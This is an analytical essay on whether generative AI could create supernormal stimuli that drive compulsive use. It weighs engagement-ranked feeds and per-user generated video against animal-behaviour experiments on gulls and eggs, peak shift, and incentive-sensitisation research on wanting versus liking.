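# Supernormal stimuli from generative AI: whether they are possible and how to detect them

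## The claim and its four premises

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus that the response evolved or was learned for. The term comes from the study of animal behaviour, where the biologist Nico Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher would ignore its own eggs in favour of a giant plaster one. In 2010, Deirdre Barrett's book *Supernormal Stimuli* extended the idea to people, with examples including processed food, pornography and television. Mishra's *Irresistible by Design* applies it to generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, sound or video. On this view, a chatbot companion offers the most appealing parts of human company, such as patience and close attention, without the friction of a real relationship.

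It is an open question whether such systems can produce supernormal stimuli, and whether those stimuli would drive compulsive use more strongly than the feeds people already scroll. Compulsive use means use that continues against the user's own considered wishes, with impaired control and some harm or loss. Many writers call this "addiction". *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (Claims Journal, 2026) notes that others advise caution with that word and prefer "problematic use", though its author belongs to a research team that sees strong evidence of addictive properties in generative AI.

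### Choosing content and making content

A ranked feed is a stream of existing items that a program chooses and orders for each user by predicted response. The "For You" page on X, formerly Twitter, works this way, and X (2026) has published its code. When someone opens the page, the system gathers recent posts from accounts that person follows, adds posts from strangers that match the person's past activity, and throws out duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts. A neural network then takes in the person's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions. These include liking the post, replying to it, dwelling on it, muting its author and reporting it. Each action has a weight, and the post's score is a sum:

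score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Posts are then ranked by score, after some adjustments, such as stopping one author from filling the page. The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A provocative post with a 5% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and the same chance of a report scores 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.30, so it ranks above the pleasant one even though readers are half as likely to like it. Twitter had released a formula of the same form some years before, the first from any major platform according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*.

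The score forecasts engagement, which means measured use of a product, such as minutes, sessions, messages, return visits, or the clicks and replies that X counts. Companies can record engagement cheaply, and it brings in revenue. During Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief Susan Li named two main drivers of revenue: the company's ability to deliver engaging experiences and its effectiveness at monetising that engagement. Li also reported that one ranking change to Reels, the short-video feed, had raised sessions on Instagram by 15 basis points, or 0.15%. Engagement figures do not measure harm, since an hour of use may count the same whether a person spends it enjoying an evening language lesson or unable to stop scrolling at three in the morning.

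Per-user generation means making new content for one user, adjusted to that user's earlier responses. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, does something close to this with advertisements, as *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. Software turns every video into two sets of codes, one for its content (things and topics) and one for its style (rhythm, atmosphere). A recommendation model uses a user's profile and history to predict the codes of the video that would interest them next. An ordinary feed built on such codes would look up an existing video, but Kuaishou's system passes them to a language model, which writes shot-by-shot instructions. Three software agents then plan the pictures, sound and effects and call on other models to produce them. Kuaishou uses viewers' feedback for further training. In live tests on a platform with more than 400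 million daily users, advertising revenue was up to 1.87% higher than with a strong system that retrieved videos from a fixed pool.

This system still does not make a separate video for each user. It stores finished videos under their codes, so that users with the same predicted interest can share one, and the product on sale limits what a video can show. *Google Wants To Make a 24/7 AI TV Channel* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Google has filed a patent for a channel of generated programmes in which the viewer is the protagonist. The system would fill a template with the viewer's profile, most-watched videos and favourite genres, and splice advertisements into the result. Koebler notes that technology companies often file patents that never become products. But Mark Zuckerberg has publicly described a similar goal, telling investors on the July call that Meta's image and video models would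 add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to posts from friends and creators.

### Two senses of "reward"

The word "reward" has two meanings here, and arguments go wrong when writers switch between them. In machine learning, a reward is a number assigned to a model's output during training, which adjusts the model to make outputs with high numbers more likely. At Kuaishou, the number comes mainly from user feedback, with video quality and the match to the user's predicted interest as constraints.

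In psychology and neuroscience, reward is a brain process through which food, company, a win or a drug comes to attract a person and strengthen the behaviour that led to it. The German broadcaster DW uses the word in this sense when it says short videos are hard to stop watching because of their effect on the brain's reward system.

Reward in training and reward in the brain are connected when the training number comes from behaviour that the brain process drives. Even then, the two can differ. If a man whose washing machine has broken clicks on an advertisement for a new one, the click works well as a training reward but involves little that a neuroscientist would recognise as craving. So a system that maximises reward does not necessarily maximise anyone's pleasure or desire. Showing that it does requires a further argument about which behaviour the company records and what produces that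 behaviour.

### The "digital heroin" paper

Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) presented *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, whose full title ends with the words "digital heroin", at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The paper argues that three things together will fuel compulsive consumption on an unprecedented scale: a feedback loop that takes only seconds from a user's response to the next piece of content, output personalised on the fly, and a business objective such as maximum engagement. Adolescents, it argues, are at particular risk. It calls on governments to control such systems somewhat as they control addictive substances, above all for minors.

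The objective sets the direction in which the content changes, personalisation lets it change differently for each user, and the short loop allows frequent corrections. A creator who posts one video a week can respond to the audience about fifty times a year, whereas a system that made a new twenty-second clip after every response could adjust 180 times in an hour.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the technical case in a post that The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* reproduces. Human creators guess what people like and a ranking algorithm estimates who should see it, a combination Karpathy calls "a very, very poor optimizer". A generated video is the output of a neural network, so engineers can calculate how a small change in the network's parameters would alter the video. They can then adjust the parameters step by step to improve whatever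 score they choose, such as minutes watched or the width of the viewer's pupils. But the calculation covers only the network, because nobody has equations for how the viewer will respond. Engineers therefore also need either a second model that predicts the response, with some error, or trial and error on real people.

The position paper by Khraishi and colleagues draws on clinical observations of social media addiction and on neuroscientific studies of feedback and dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system. That research concerns older media, so applying it to real-time generation is an inference. The Algorithmic Bridge goes much further and asserts that a dedicated network could make something ten or a hundred times more addictive than anything now imaginable, but it offers no measurement to support either figure. Direct research was still scarce in 2026. For *Brainrot*,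 Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) ran a keyword search on the titles and abstracts of papers at the main AI conferences. Among some 18,000 papers from 2025, they found ten on threats to cognitive and mental health and only two on addiction. A keyword search misses work that uses other terms, but hardly enough to change this conclusion.

### Four premises

Heroin reaches its receptors in the brain as a chemical. A video has to go in through the eyes and ears, and whatever power it has must come from the way people respond to sights and sounds. This is why the comparison with a drug needs something like a supernormal stimulus to carry it. Spelled out, the argument rests on four premises:

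1. Exaggeration: people respond to some artificial stimuli more strongly than to natural ones.
2. Reach: a generator fitted to one person finds stronger stimuli than a feed can select.
3. Persistence: a strong response turns into "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cues exert on behaviour, and this "wanting" outlasts "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself.
4. Pressure: training on user response pushes systems towards such stimuli.

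Exaggeration is the premise with the longest history, going back to the experiments with eggs and gulls. In people, it is easier to claim than to demonstrate. Mishra's list of ways in which a chatbot outdoes a friend is plausible, but a more patient listener is a supernormal stimulus only if people respond to it more strongly than to a good human listener. Showing this requires comparing people's responses to both, which a list of features can't replace.

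Reach is the premise that sets AI apart from what came before. A feed can only choose among existing videos, while a generator can make new ones, so in principle it can produce a stronger stimulus than any feed could find. How much stronger depends on how good the best items in a large platform's enormous stock already are, and on whether the system can identify a better one from the noisy evidence of one person's clicks. In the test by Cheng and colleagues, a rare direct comparison, generating items brought in less than two per cent more advertising revenue than choosing existing ones. That is far from tenfold, though revenue may say little about how strongly anyone responded, and the technique is new.

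People can tire of something that gripped them at first, so the claim also depends on Persistence. Repeated exposure must leave the pull intact or increase it, while enjoyment stays flat or fades. The theory of incentive sensitisation describes this pattern for drugs. Robert Mahari, interviewed in Pondering AI's *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari*, voices much the same worry as Khraishi and colleagues, and adds that definitions of addiction usually require negative consequences as well as a recurring behaviour. He finds the recurrence relatively easy to foresee, but the consequences need separate evidence.

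Pressure concerns companies and training methods more than minds. If strong stimuli raise the metric that training rewards, the system will drift towards them even if nobody intends harm or thinks in those terms. Meta's remarks to investors and Kuaishou's training objective show that the conditions for this exist, since money is tied to engagement and models are trained on user response. Other forces work against the drift. X gives negative weights to muting, blocking and reporting, and Meta lets Instagram users adjust their recommendations in plain language. A company that sells flat subscriptions and pays for the computing behind every reply may gain little from a customer's fifth hour of use. Chalkidis and Søgaard, however, see no apparent economic incentive for AI companies to encourage users to disengage. Even if they are right, a general push towards engagement isn't enough to establish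 Pressure, because a system can also increase usage by being more useful.

### How the claim can fail

Suppose an app makes twenty-second clips for a student named Mara and adjusts each one to her response to the last. Exaggeration fails if nothing the app makes, however polished, moves her more than the ordinary sights and voices it imitates. The app then offers her only convenience. Reach fails if some clips do have an outsized effect on her, but a good feed would have found equally strong ones among the millions that people have already uploaded. Generation then adds nothing to an existing problem. Persistence fails if the app does outperform the feed and enthralls Mara for nine days, but she gets bored on the tenth and deletes it. Pressure fails if the right clips could hook her, but the company trains its model on her answer, a day later, to whether the time was well spent, and this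 training never moves the model towards those clips.

The argument needs all four premises, so it is less likely to be right than it sounds when told as a single story. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument about a 24% chance. The premises are probably not independent, so this figure is only a guide to how quickly doubts add up.

Mara could also end up in trouble even if every clip she sees is mediocre. If one in ten is funny, at unpredictable intervals, and the next clip starts automatically, she may keep watching in case it is a funny one, much as a gambler stays at a slot machine long after its symbols have lost their novelty. Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes this route in existing digital products, where unpredictable rewards encourage repeated checking,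 and notes that chatbots reduce friction with suggested prompts and follow-up questions. This account does not involve an exaggerated stimulus. A survey that found many compulsive users of an AI product would therefore not settle whether Exaggeration or Reach is true, and an experiment that refuted Exaggeration would not show that the product is safe.

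## What a supernormal stimulus is

Most of the measurements behind the first premise, Exaggeration, come from birds. In a typical experiment, a researcher shows an animal a natural object, or a faithful copy, then an altered version, and counts how often the animal makes a particular response to each. If the altered version proves supernormal, that result applies only to the response measured, the natural object used for comparison, and the test conditions.

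### The red rod

Newly hatched herring gulls peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks pecked even more at a thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which looks very little like a gull.

*Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) repeated the comparison with a closely related species. Ross-Smith hatched 31 chicks in an incubator so that none had seen a parent, then waved each object about two centimetres in front of each chick and counted pecks for 30 seconds. The rod drew 21.7 pecks on average, 27% more than the 17.1 drawn by a flat card model of a gull's head. The card is a fair substitute for a parent, because in a separate test chicks pecked at card heads about as often as at the heads of real, recently dead gulls.

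How much more the chicks pecked at the rod than at the plain head depended on which other models they saw. In one experiment, the other models were card heads that each had one feature of the rod, and the plain head drew 10.4 pecks to the rod's 20.9. In another, the other heads each had three of the rod's four features, and the plain head drew 20.1 pecks to the rod's 22.0, a difference small enough to be chance. The plain head's count nearly doubled between experiments, while the rod's hardly changed. Ross-Smith suggests that a run of very attractive models had raised the chicks' general level of pecking. A measure of how much stronger a supernormal stimulus is therefore means little without a description of the alternatives.

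The single-feature heads also show which parts of the rod matter. White stripes raised pecking from 10.4 to 17.1 and a red bill raised it to 13.9, while a longer or thinner bill made almost no difference. Yet no gull has white rings on its bill, so the most powerful part of the rod does not exaggerate a feature of the parent. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod might resemble the bill as a crouching chick sees it from below, but Ross-Smith's model of that view drew only 16.2 pecks, no better than the side view. Ross-Smith found some support for the idea that the rod resembles food, such as the reddish, segmented worms that parents bring to young chicks. The chicks' response could also be an accident of how their nervous system works. In either case, someone trying to improve on a gull's bill by making it longer, thinner and redder would have missed the white rings.

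The effect also varies between species. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman found that a long, thin bill did not clearly draw more pecks from laughing gull chicks than a normal one.

### Tinbergen's counts and their repetition

In a related experiment that textbooks often cite, Tinbergen varied the colour of the bill patch, and chicks supposedly preferred red. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports that, in the data Tinbergen published in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch. Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other. He adjusted the figures to allow for this but never ran the corrected experiment.

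ten Cate and colleagues ran both versions with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, it did not come first. When they showed all the models equally often, it did. The extra showings had caused a disproportionate drop in the chicks' interest in red.

The preference for red therefore still holds, but the 2009 experiment is stronger evidence for it than Tinbergen's counts. Red is the natural colour, so the preference shows what chicks respond to on a real parent and is not a supernormal effect. The evidence for a supernormal effect in gull chicks comes from the rod, which Ross-Smith tested with chicks that had never met a parent. Tinbergen and Perdeck had taken their chicks from the nest, where some might already have been fed.

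Chicks' responses change quickly with experience. Ross-Smith showed each of the 31 chicks every object only once, with breaks of about 20 minutes, and they still pecked less at the third object than at the first. Food has a larger effect. Ross-Smith describes earlier work in which chicks learned to peck most at models of another species' head because the models came with food. One black-headed gull chick, raised by kittiwakes, had a kittiwake chick's preferences within three days of hatching. Black-headed gull chicks also lose interest in a red bill, normally a powerful stimulus for them, if it never brings food. Experience can therefore change an inborn preference within days, and an exaggerated stimulus that never brings a reward may lose its effect.

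### Oversized eggs

When an egg lies just outside the nest, a gull rolls it back in with its bill. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, used this habit to find out what kind of egg a gull prefers. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he painted about two hundred dummies with different patterns and also made glass, square and giant eggs. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, describes how Baerends, Rudolf Drent and their group offered herring gulls pairs of dummies over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974.

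Juan Delius summarised the results in a 1984 review of Baerends and Drent's monograph, *The Herring Gull and its Egg. Part II*. The dummy eggs ranged from half to twice the normal length, and gulls were more likely to retrieve the larger ones, even though an egg of twice the length has eight times the volume. The gulls also had a weaker preference for normal size, which Baerends and Drent, having watched the birds, attributed to fear of the biggest dummies. Size, shape, colour and speckling each added to an egg's appeal. A green dummy that was half as large again as a real egg and densely covered in dark speckles clearly outdid real eggs.

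Delius found the test procedure hard to replicate and seemingly arbitrary in places, and thought the book did not adequately explain why dummies made to imitate ordinary eggs did worse than real ones. The artificial eggs started at a disadvantage, so exaggeration had to make up for that before a dummy could do better than a real egg. A generated face or voice that seems slightly wrong may have the same problem.

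### Peak shift

Experiments on learning suggest why exaggeration works. In 1959 Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit with light of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, and gave them nothing for pecking at a nearby wavelength. When he later tested a range of colours, the birds pecked most at a wavelength beyond 550, on the side away from the unrewarded one. This shift of the strongest response from the rewarded stimulus to one further from the unrewarded stimulus is called peak shift. Ghirlanda and Enquist point out in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that the shift was larger when the two training colours were closer together, and that rewarding a single colour produces no shift.

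The classic explanation goes back to Kenneth Spence in 1937. Reward builds up a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and fades on either side. Lack of reward builds up a tendency to hold back, centred on the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's response is the difference between the two. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1, and make the tendency to hold back half as strong:

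R(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5·exp(−(x+1)²/2)

| Stimulus x | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Response R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
| 0.29 | 0.959 | 0.218 | 0.741 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.068 | 0.539 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.006 | 0.130 |

The top of a bell curve is nearly flat, so the tendency to respond falls only slightly just to the right of 0. The tendency to hold back is already on its steep slope there and falls faster. The response peaks where the two tendencies fall at the same rate, which is where x = 0.5·(x+1)·exp(−x−0.5). The solution is near x = 0.29, where the response is about 6% above the response at 0. By x = 1, a full step beyond the rewarded stimulus, the response is well below the one the animal was trained to give.

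The 6% depends on the numbers chosen. If the tendency to hold back were as strong as the tendency to respond, the peak would move to about 0.54 and be 42% above the response at 0, although both responses would be weaker than before. In either case, exaggeration strengthens the response only over a short distance, and further exaggeration weakens it.

People show peak shift too, but the way they understand a task can remove it. In *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, participants who learned to respond to lines at particular angles showed the shift. It disappeared in another group told to read the lines as the hands of a clock. A gull chick cannot follow such an instruction, so results from gulls may not apply to adults who know what they are looking at.

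### When more is always better

Subtracting one bell curve from another always produces a peak, but some responses keep rising as a stimulus becomes more intense. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviews many experiments on insects, fish, birds, mammals and other animals, and distinguishes two kinds of change in a stimulus. Changing a light from green to yellow redistributes a roughly constant amount of stimulation among the cells of the eye. Along dimensions like this, responses peak close to the familiar stimulus, and the peak is not much higher than the response to the familiar stimulus. Making a light brighter or a sound louder increases the total stimulation. Along these intensity dimensions, responses often keep rising as intensity increases, and some new stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than the familiar one.

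Their earlier paper explains the difference by how strongly each stimulus activates different cells in the sense organs. The overlap between two stimuli is the sum, over all cells, of the product of the cell's two activations, so it is large when both stimuli strongly activate the same cells. An animal should respond most to a stimulus that overlaps a lot with the rewarded stimulus and little with the unrewarded one.

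Suppose a rewarded light activates a single cell to 0.6 and a dimmer, unrewarded light activates it to 0.2. For a test light that activates the cell to level L, the difference in overlap is 0.6L − 0.2L = 0.4L. This score is 0.24 for the rewarded light and 0.36 for a light that activates the cell to 0.9. The score ranks stimuli and does not predict the number of pecks, but the ranking has no peak because the score rises until the cell can respond no further. With colour, moving further along the spectrum activates some cells more and others less, so the overlap with the rewarded colour eventually shrinks and a peak appears.

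The rule also works in reverse. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite an experiment in which some rats were rewarded for responding to noise at 78 decibels but not at 87, and others for the opposite. In both groups, responding rose from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one and kept rising beyond it, so the rats rewarded at 78 decibels responded even more to quieter noise.

Even these gradients have limits. Pigeons trained to tell two brightnesses apart, then tested over a wide enough range, all responded most to a brightness short of the extreme. Herring gulls preferred lighter grey eggs to darker ones but did not reliably prefer pure white. The gulls also seemed to fear very large eggs, which suggests another limit, since the same increase that makes something more attractive can also make it alarming.

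Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormality. Ross-Smith notes one reason to distinguish them. Peak shift exaggerates a feature that the animal already knows, but animals sometimes prefer features that the natural object lacks. Female least auklets, for instance, prefer males with artificial crests, although males of their species have none. The white rings on the rod seem to be another example, unless chicks treat the rod as food.

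### One-sided selection

A chick straight from the incubator has had no training, so its preference for the rod must come from something else. Staddon (1975) proposed in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* that natural selection can produce something like peak shift over generations when only mistakes in one direction reduce fitness.

Small round objects are common on beaches, and a gull that rolls a pebble into its nest and sits on it wastes effort, so selection favours gulls that reject small objects. Eggs of twice the normal length do not occur in nature, so a preference for them does no harm and selection never removes it. The rule "bigger is better" works well enough among the objects a gull normally meets, and fails only when a biologist gives it a giant egg.

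This account predicts that supernormal effects should occur in the direction where nature contained nothing harmful to respond to. Where errors in both directions were harmful, the preference should stay close to the natural value. The account is harder to test than peak shift because nobody has a record of the eggs and pebbles that ancestral gulls encountered. It also makes it easy to invent plausible explanations of human behavior after the fact, since almost any modern temptation can be described as something our ancestors never had too much of.

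### Evidence in people

Barrett said in an interview with Rorotoko that Tinbergen gave humans only "the occasional sentence or two". Barrett's book went much further. In The Scientist, Barrett describes female chickadees choosing small males that researchers had fitted with pointed caps, and asks how different "our endless wars" are.

Some of the best evidence comes from food. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health reported a trial in which 20 adults lived in a clinic for four weeks and ate as much as they liked. They spent two weeks on ultra-processed food and two on minimally processed food, with meals matched for the calories, sugar, fat and fibre on offer. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. The design is similar to that of the gull experiments because it compares the same people's response to two alternatives. However,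 the trial did not identify which feature of the ultra-processed diet made people eat more, and the participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant.

In 1994, David Perrett and colleagues tested how exaggeration affects the attractiveness of faces. They blended photographs of women into an average face, then blended only the faces that people had rated most attractive. Viewers preferred the second blend. When the researchers exaggerated its differences from the average face by half, viewers liked the result even more. Artists may have found something similar. Ross-Smith cites work by Costa and Corazza, who compared painted portraits with photographs and found that painters tended to enlarge and round the eyes and lips.

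There is similar evidence for bodies. Paul Morris and colleagues filmed women walking in flat shoes and in high heels, reduced each film to moving points of light, and found that viewers judged the walk in heels more attractive. In both this study and Perrett's, however, viewers only gave ratings. Neither study tested whether they could stop looking, and preferring one picture to another does not necessarily lead to a habit.

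Pornography is a less clear case. Watching it alone differs from being with a partner in effort, risk and availability as well as in the stimulus, so frequent viewing does not show that the images draw a stronger response than a partner does. With wars and melodrama, it is hard even to name the natural object that an experimenter would compare with the artificial one. Here Barrett's use of the idea is an analogy, perhaps a useful one, but it is not evidence that a video or a chatbot is supernormal.

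### Stronger than what

Unlike an artificial gull's egg, a video often has no obvious natural counterpart. A clip of a smiling face could be compared with a face seen in person, but a forty-second recipe video with a cut every two seconds does not correspond to anything in nature. It makes sense to compare such clips with other videos.

Conversation is an easier case because people have always talked to each other, but a fair test must still control for availability. Suppose a man spends an hour a day with a chatbot and ten minutes with his brother. The chatbot may draw the stronger response, or it may simply be available at two in the morning, when his brother is asleep. Ross-Smith held the rod and the head at the same distance from the chick and counted for the same 30 seconds. An equivalent chatbot test would give people equal access to the program and to a good human listener, on the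 same topics and at the same hours, and measure which they chose and for how long.

Because of these differences, "supernormal" can mean three things when people apply it to generated content:

- It draws a stronger response than its natural counterpart, such as a live face or a human listener.
- It draws a stronger response than the best item that people have made, such as the funniest video ever uploaded.
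- It draws a stronger response than the best item that a feed would select for this user.

Suppose that in ten minutes Mara, the student with the app that makes short clips, laughs 8 times with a witty friend, 11 times at clips her feed selects, and 12 times at clips the app makes. Suppose also that the millions of uploaded videos include ten minutes that would make her laugh 16 times, but her feed hasn't shown her them. The app then makes her laugh more than her friend or her feed does, but it falls well short of the best human comedy. It would be false to call the app funnier than anything people have made, but Mara might still have good reason to switch to it from her feed.

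Whether a stimulus is supernormal depends just as much on which response is measured. Mara might laugh more at the app but spend longer with the feed. The app would then be supernormal for laughter, while the feed would be the stronger stimulus for time spent. Generated images can activate some neurons more strongly than photographs do, but a neuron's activity is a different response from continuing to watch.

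### How much of the premise holds

Exaggeration requires only that a stimulus produce a stronger response than its natural counterpart, and it is well supported as a general claim. It holds for gulls, and the evidence on food and faces makes it likely for people. But it does little to distinguish generative AI from what came before. A painted portrait or a pair of high heels can satisfy it, so a generated face that did the same would not be new in that respect. Reach concerns whether a generator can produce a stronger response than a feed, and the experiments on birds leave that open.

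They do suggest where large effects are likely. Responses increase most steeply along intensity dimensions, but human producers can already make videos loud, bright and saturated, and a screen's maximum brightness is the same for human-made and generated pictures. Most of what a generator could adjust for one person, such as a face, a voice or the course of a story, seems closer to a rearrangement, where the strongest response is to something near the familiar stimulus and is not much stronger than the response to the familiar stimulus itself. This is an extrapolation from simple lights and tones, and it may not hold for something as complex as a story.

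The best argument for a larger effect is that small gains can add up. Each feature of Baerends's eggs contributed, and in Ross-Smith's single-feature experiment the separate gains from the rod's four features came to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's total advantage of 10.5. A generator can change ten things at once, and if each change raised a user's response by 6% and the effects added, the total gain would be 60%. But Ross-Smith also found a limit. A card head with stripes, a red bill and extra length drew 22.3 pecks, as many as the rod, so the missing fourth feature made no difference. How soon people reach such a limit with a video or a conversation is unknown and would have to be measured separately for each response.

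## Wanting more without liking more

Some people who have given up a drug go back to it months or years later, long after withdrawal has ended, even though they no longer expect to enjoy it much. In 1993 Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, proposed incentive-sensitisation theory to explain why. The theory describes wanting that continues after the pleasure has faded, which is what Persistence requires. But most of the evidence for it comes from drugs, so the premise also needs some reason to think that a video or a chatbot could have the same effect.

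The theory combines three claims, which Robinson and Berridge (2024) still defend in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. The first is that repeated, intermittent use of addictive drugs makes the brain's dopamine system react more strongly in vulnerable people. The second is that this change, called sensitisation, can last for years after the last dose. The third is that dopamine drives "wanting" (the pull) but not "liking" (the pleasure). If all three are true, "wanting" grows with repeated use while "liking" stays level or declines. A sensitised system is overactive in bursts rather than constantly, mostly when a person meets or vividly imagines something linked with the drug.

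"Wanting" in this sense can be unconscious. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both buttons delivered a placebo and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

### Separating the two processes

Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Researchers use these reactions to measure "liking" separately from whether the animal will work for food. In the 1980s most neuroscientists, Berridge included, thought that dopamine produced pleasure, so removing it should have weakened the reactions to sugar. Berridge and colleagues destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas of some rats. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward voluntarily, but they licked their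 lips as usual when researchers put sugar solution into their mouths. When they learned to dislike the taste, they gaped at it, so their reactions still reflected how much they liked it.

Raising dopamine increases "wanting", again without changing "liking". *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* (Linnet, 2014) describes experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food and, separately, learned that a tone meant free food. The researchers then disconnected the lever from the food supply and played the tone. Rats with amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens, a part of the reward system where the drug raises dopamine, pressed more during the tone than rats injected with salt water. The two groups' facial reactions to sugar were the same.

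Such results may also reflect a change in how much effort animals will make for a reward. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments in which changes in dopamine altered how hard animals would work for a preferred food, but not which food they chose when neither required work. If dopamine mainly affects willingness to make an effort, it may matter less for a feed in which the next clip starts by itself.

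The results in people are less clear. Robinson and Berridge cite several studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted a reward but not how much they liked it. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (2020), Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues gave 131 healthy volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo. The volunteers then squeezed a handgrip to win chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm, and squeezing harder improved their chances. Neither drug changed how much they said they wanted or liked the rewards. Both drugs reduced effort for the milk, from an average score of 80 on the placebo to 75 on the dopamine blocker and 74 on the opioid blocker. Only the opioid blocker seemed to weaken the smiles that better-liked rewards normally produced, but the effect was not significant after correction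 for multiple tests.

The drop in effort fits the theory, but the unchanged ratings fit it only because "wanting" can be unconscious. That is plausible, but it makes questionnaires a weak test. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* reports another drug trial, in which the dopamine blocker had no significant effect on wanting and the opioid blocker had no significant effect on liking, though the researchers had not measured wanting or liking before giving the drugs.

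Music is harder for the theory to explain than sugar is, and it is more like video. According to *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, Ferreri and colleagues found that a drug that raises dopamine strengthened people's responses to music and one that blocks dopamine weakened them. If dopamine contributes to musical pleasure, "wanting" and "liking" may be less distinct for media than for food.

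More broadly, wanting and liking may rarely separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and that most exceptions involve artificial interference with dopamine, by drugs or in conditions such as addiction. Watching a video involves no such interference. The laboratory experiments show that wanting can increase without an increase in liking, but they don't show whether ordinary experience can have this effect.

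### How cues acquire pull

When a lever slides out of the wall just before food arrives, some rats go to the food dish and others go to the lever. *When cues take the wheel* (Bode, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2026) explains that both kinds of rat learn equally well that the lever predicts food. The rats that approach the lever, known as sign-trackers, also become attracted to the lever itself and will work just to see it. Human adults rarely walk up to a cue like this, so researchers look for subtler signs, such as looking at it repeatedly. Robinson and Berridge mention drug users who pick up pebbles that resemble lumps of the drug.

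How strongly a cue triggers wanting also depends on the situation. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight, when they know they cannot smoke, but begin to feel it as landing approaches.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, express the idea as an equation. Through repeated pairing with a reward, a cue acquires a learned value V. When the animal meets the cue again, the current state of its body and brain sets a gain factor, κ (kappa), that multiplies this value:

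"wanting" = κ × V

κ is 1 when the animal is in the same state as during learning. Hunger or sensitisation raises it above 1, and a full stomach lowers it below 1. In the model's simulations, V grows with the number of pairings t as 1.3 × (1 − exp(−t/3)), which gives about 1.25 after ten pairings. If sensitisation then raises κ to 4, the pull of the cue rises to 5.0. If the animal is full and κ drops to 0.2, the pull falls to 0.25. V stays at 1.25 in both cases because the animal has learned nothing new about the reward. A sensitised person could therefore feel four times the pull while expecting the same amount of pleasure as before.

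In standard models of learning, the value of a cue changes only after the animal experiences the reward again. Zhang and colleagues tested this with salt. Rats learned that a tone came before an unpleasant squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time. When the tone sounded again, before the rats had tasted any more salt, neurons in a reward area fired as strongly as they did for a tone that signalled sugar.

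Multiplying by κ cannot turn a negative value into a positive one, so for such reversals the model adds the natural logarithm of κ to V instead. With V at −1.25 and κ at 5, the result is −1.25 + 1.61 = 0.36, a mild attraction. Having two equations makes the model easier to fit to the data, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the theory. But the salt result itself is hard to explain if a cue's attraction depends only on memories of past rewards.

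### Other explanations of addiction

For much of the twentieth century, most researchers thought people stayed addicted to escape withdrawal. In opponent-process theory, a more precise version of this view, the pleasure of a drug triggers an opposing, unpleasant reaction, which grows with each use until relief becomes the main reason to take the drug. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people use drugs for relief. But if relief were the main cause, getting through withdrawal would end the addiction, and it often doesn't. Cocaine can be highly addictive although its withdrawal symptoms may be modest and brief.

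Habit theories hold that repeating an action in a situation eventually lets the situation alone trigger it. This explains absent-minded drug use well. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie, for example, told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was already smoking. Habit explains less well the behavior of someone who has to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate a price, often under new circumstances each day. Some habit theorists have added a feeling that the person "must do" the action, but Robinson and Berridge reply that this reintroduces motivation.

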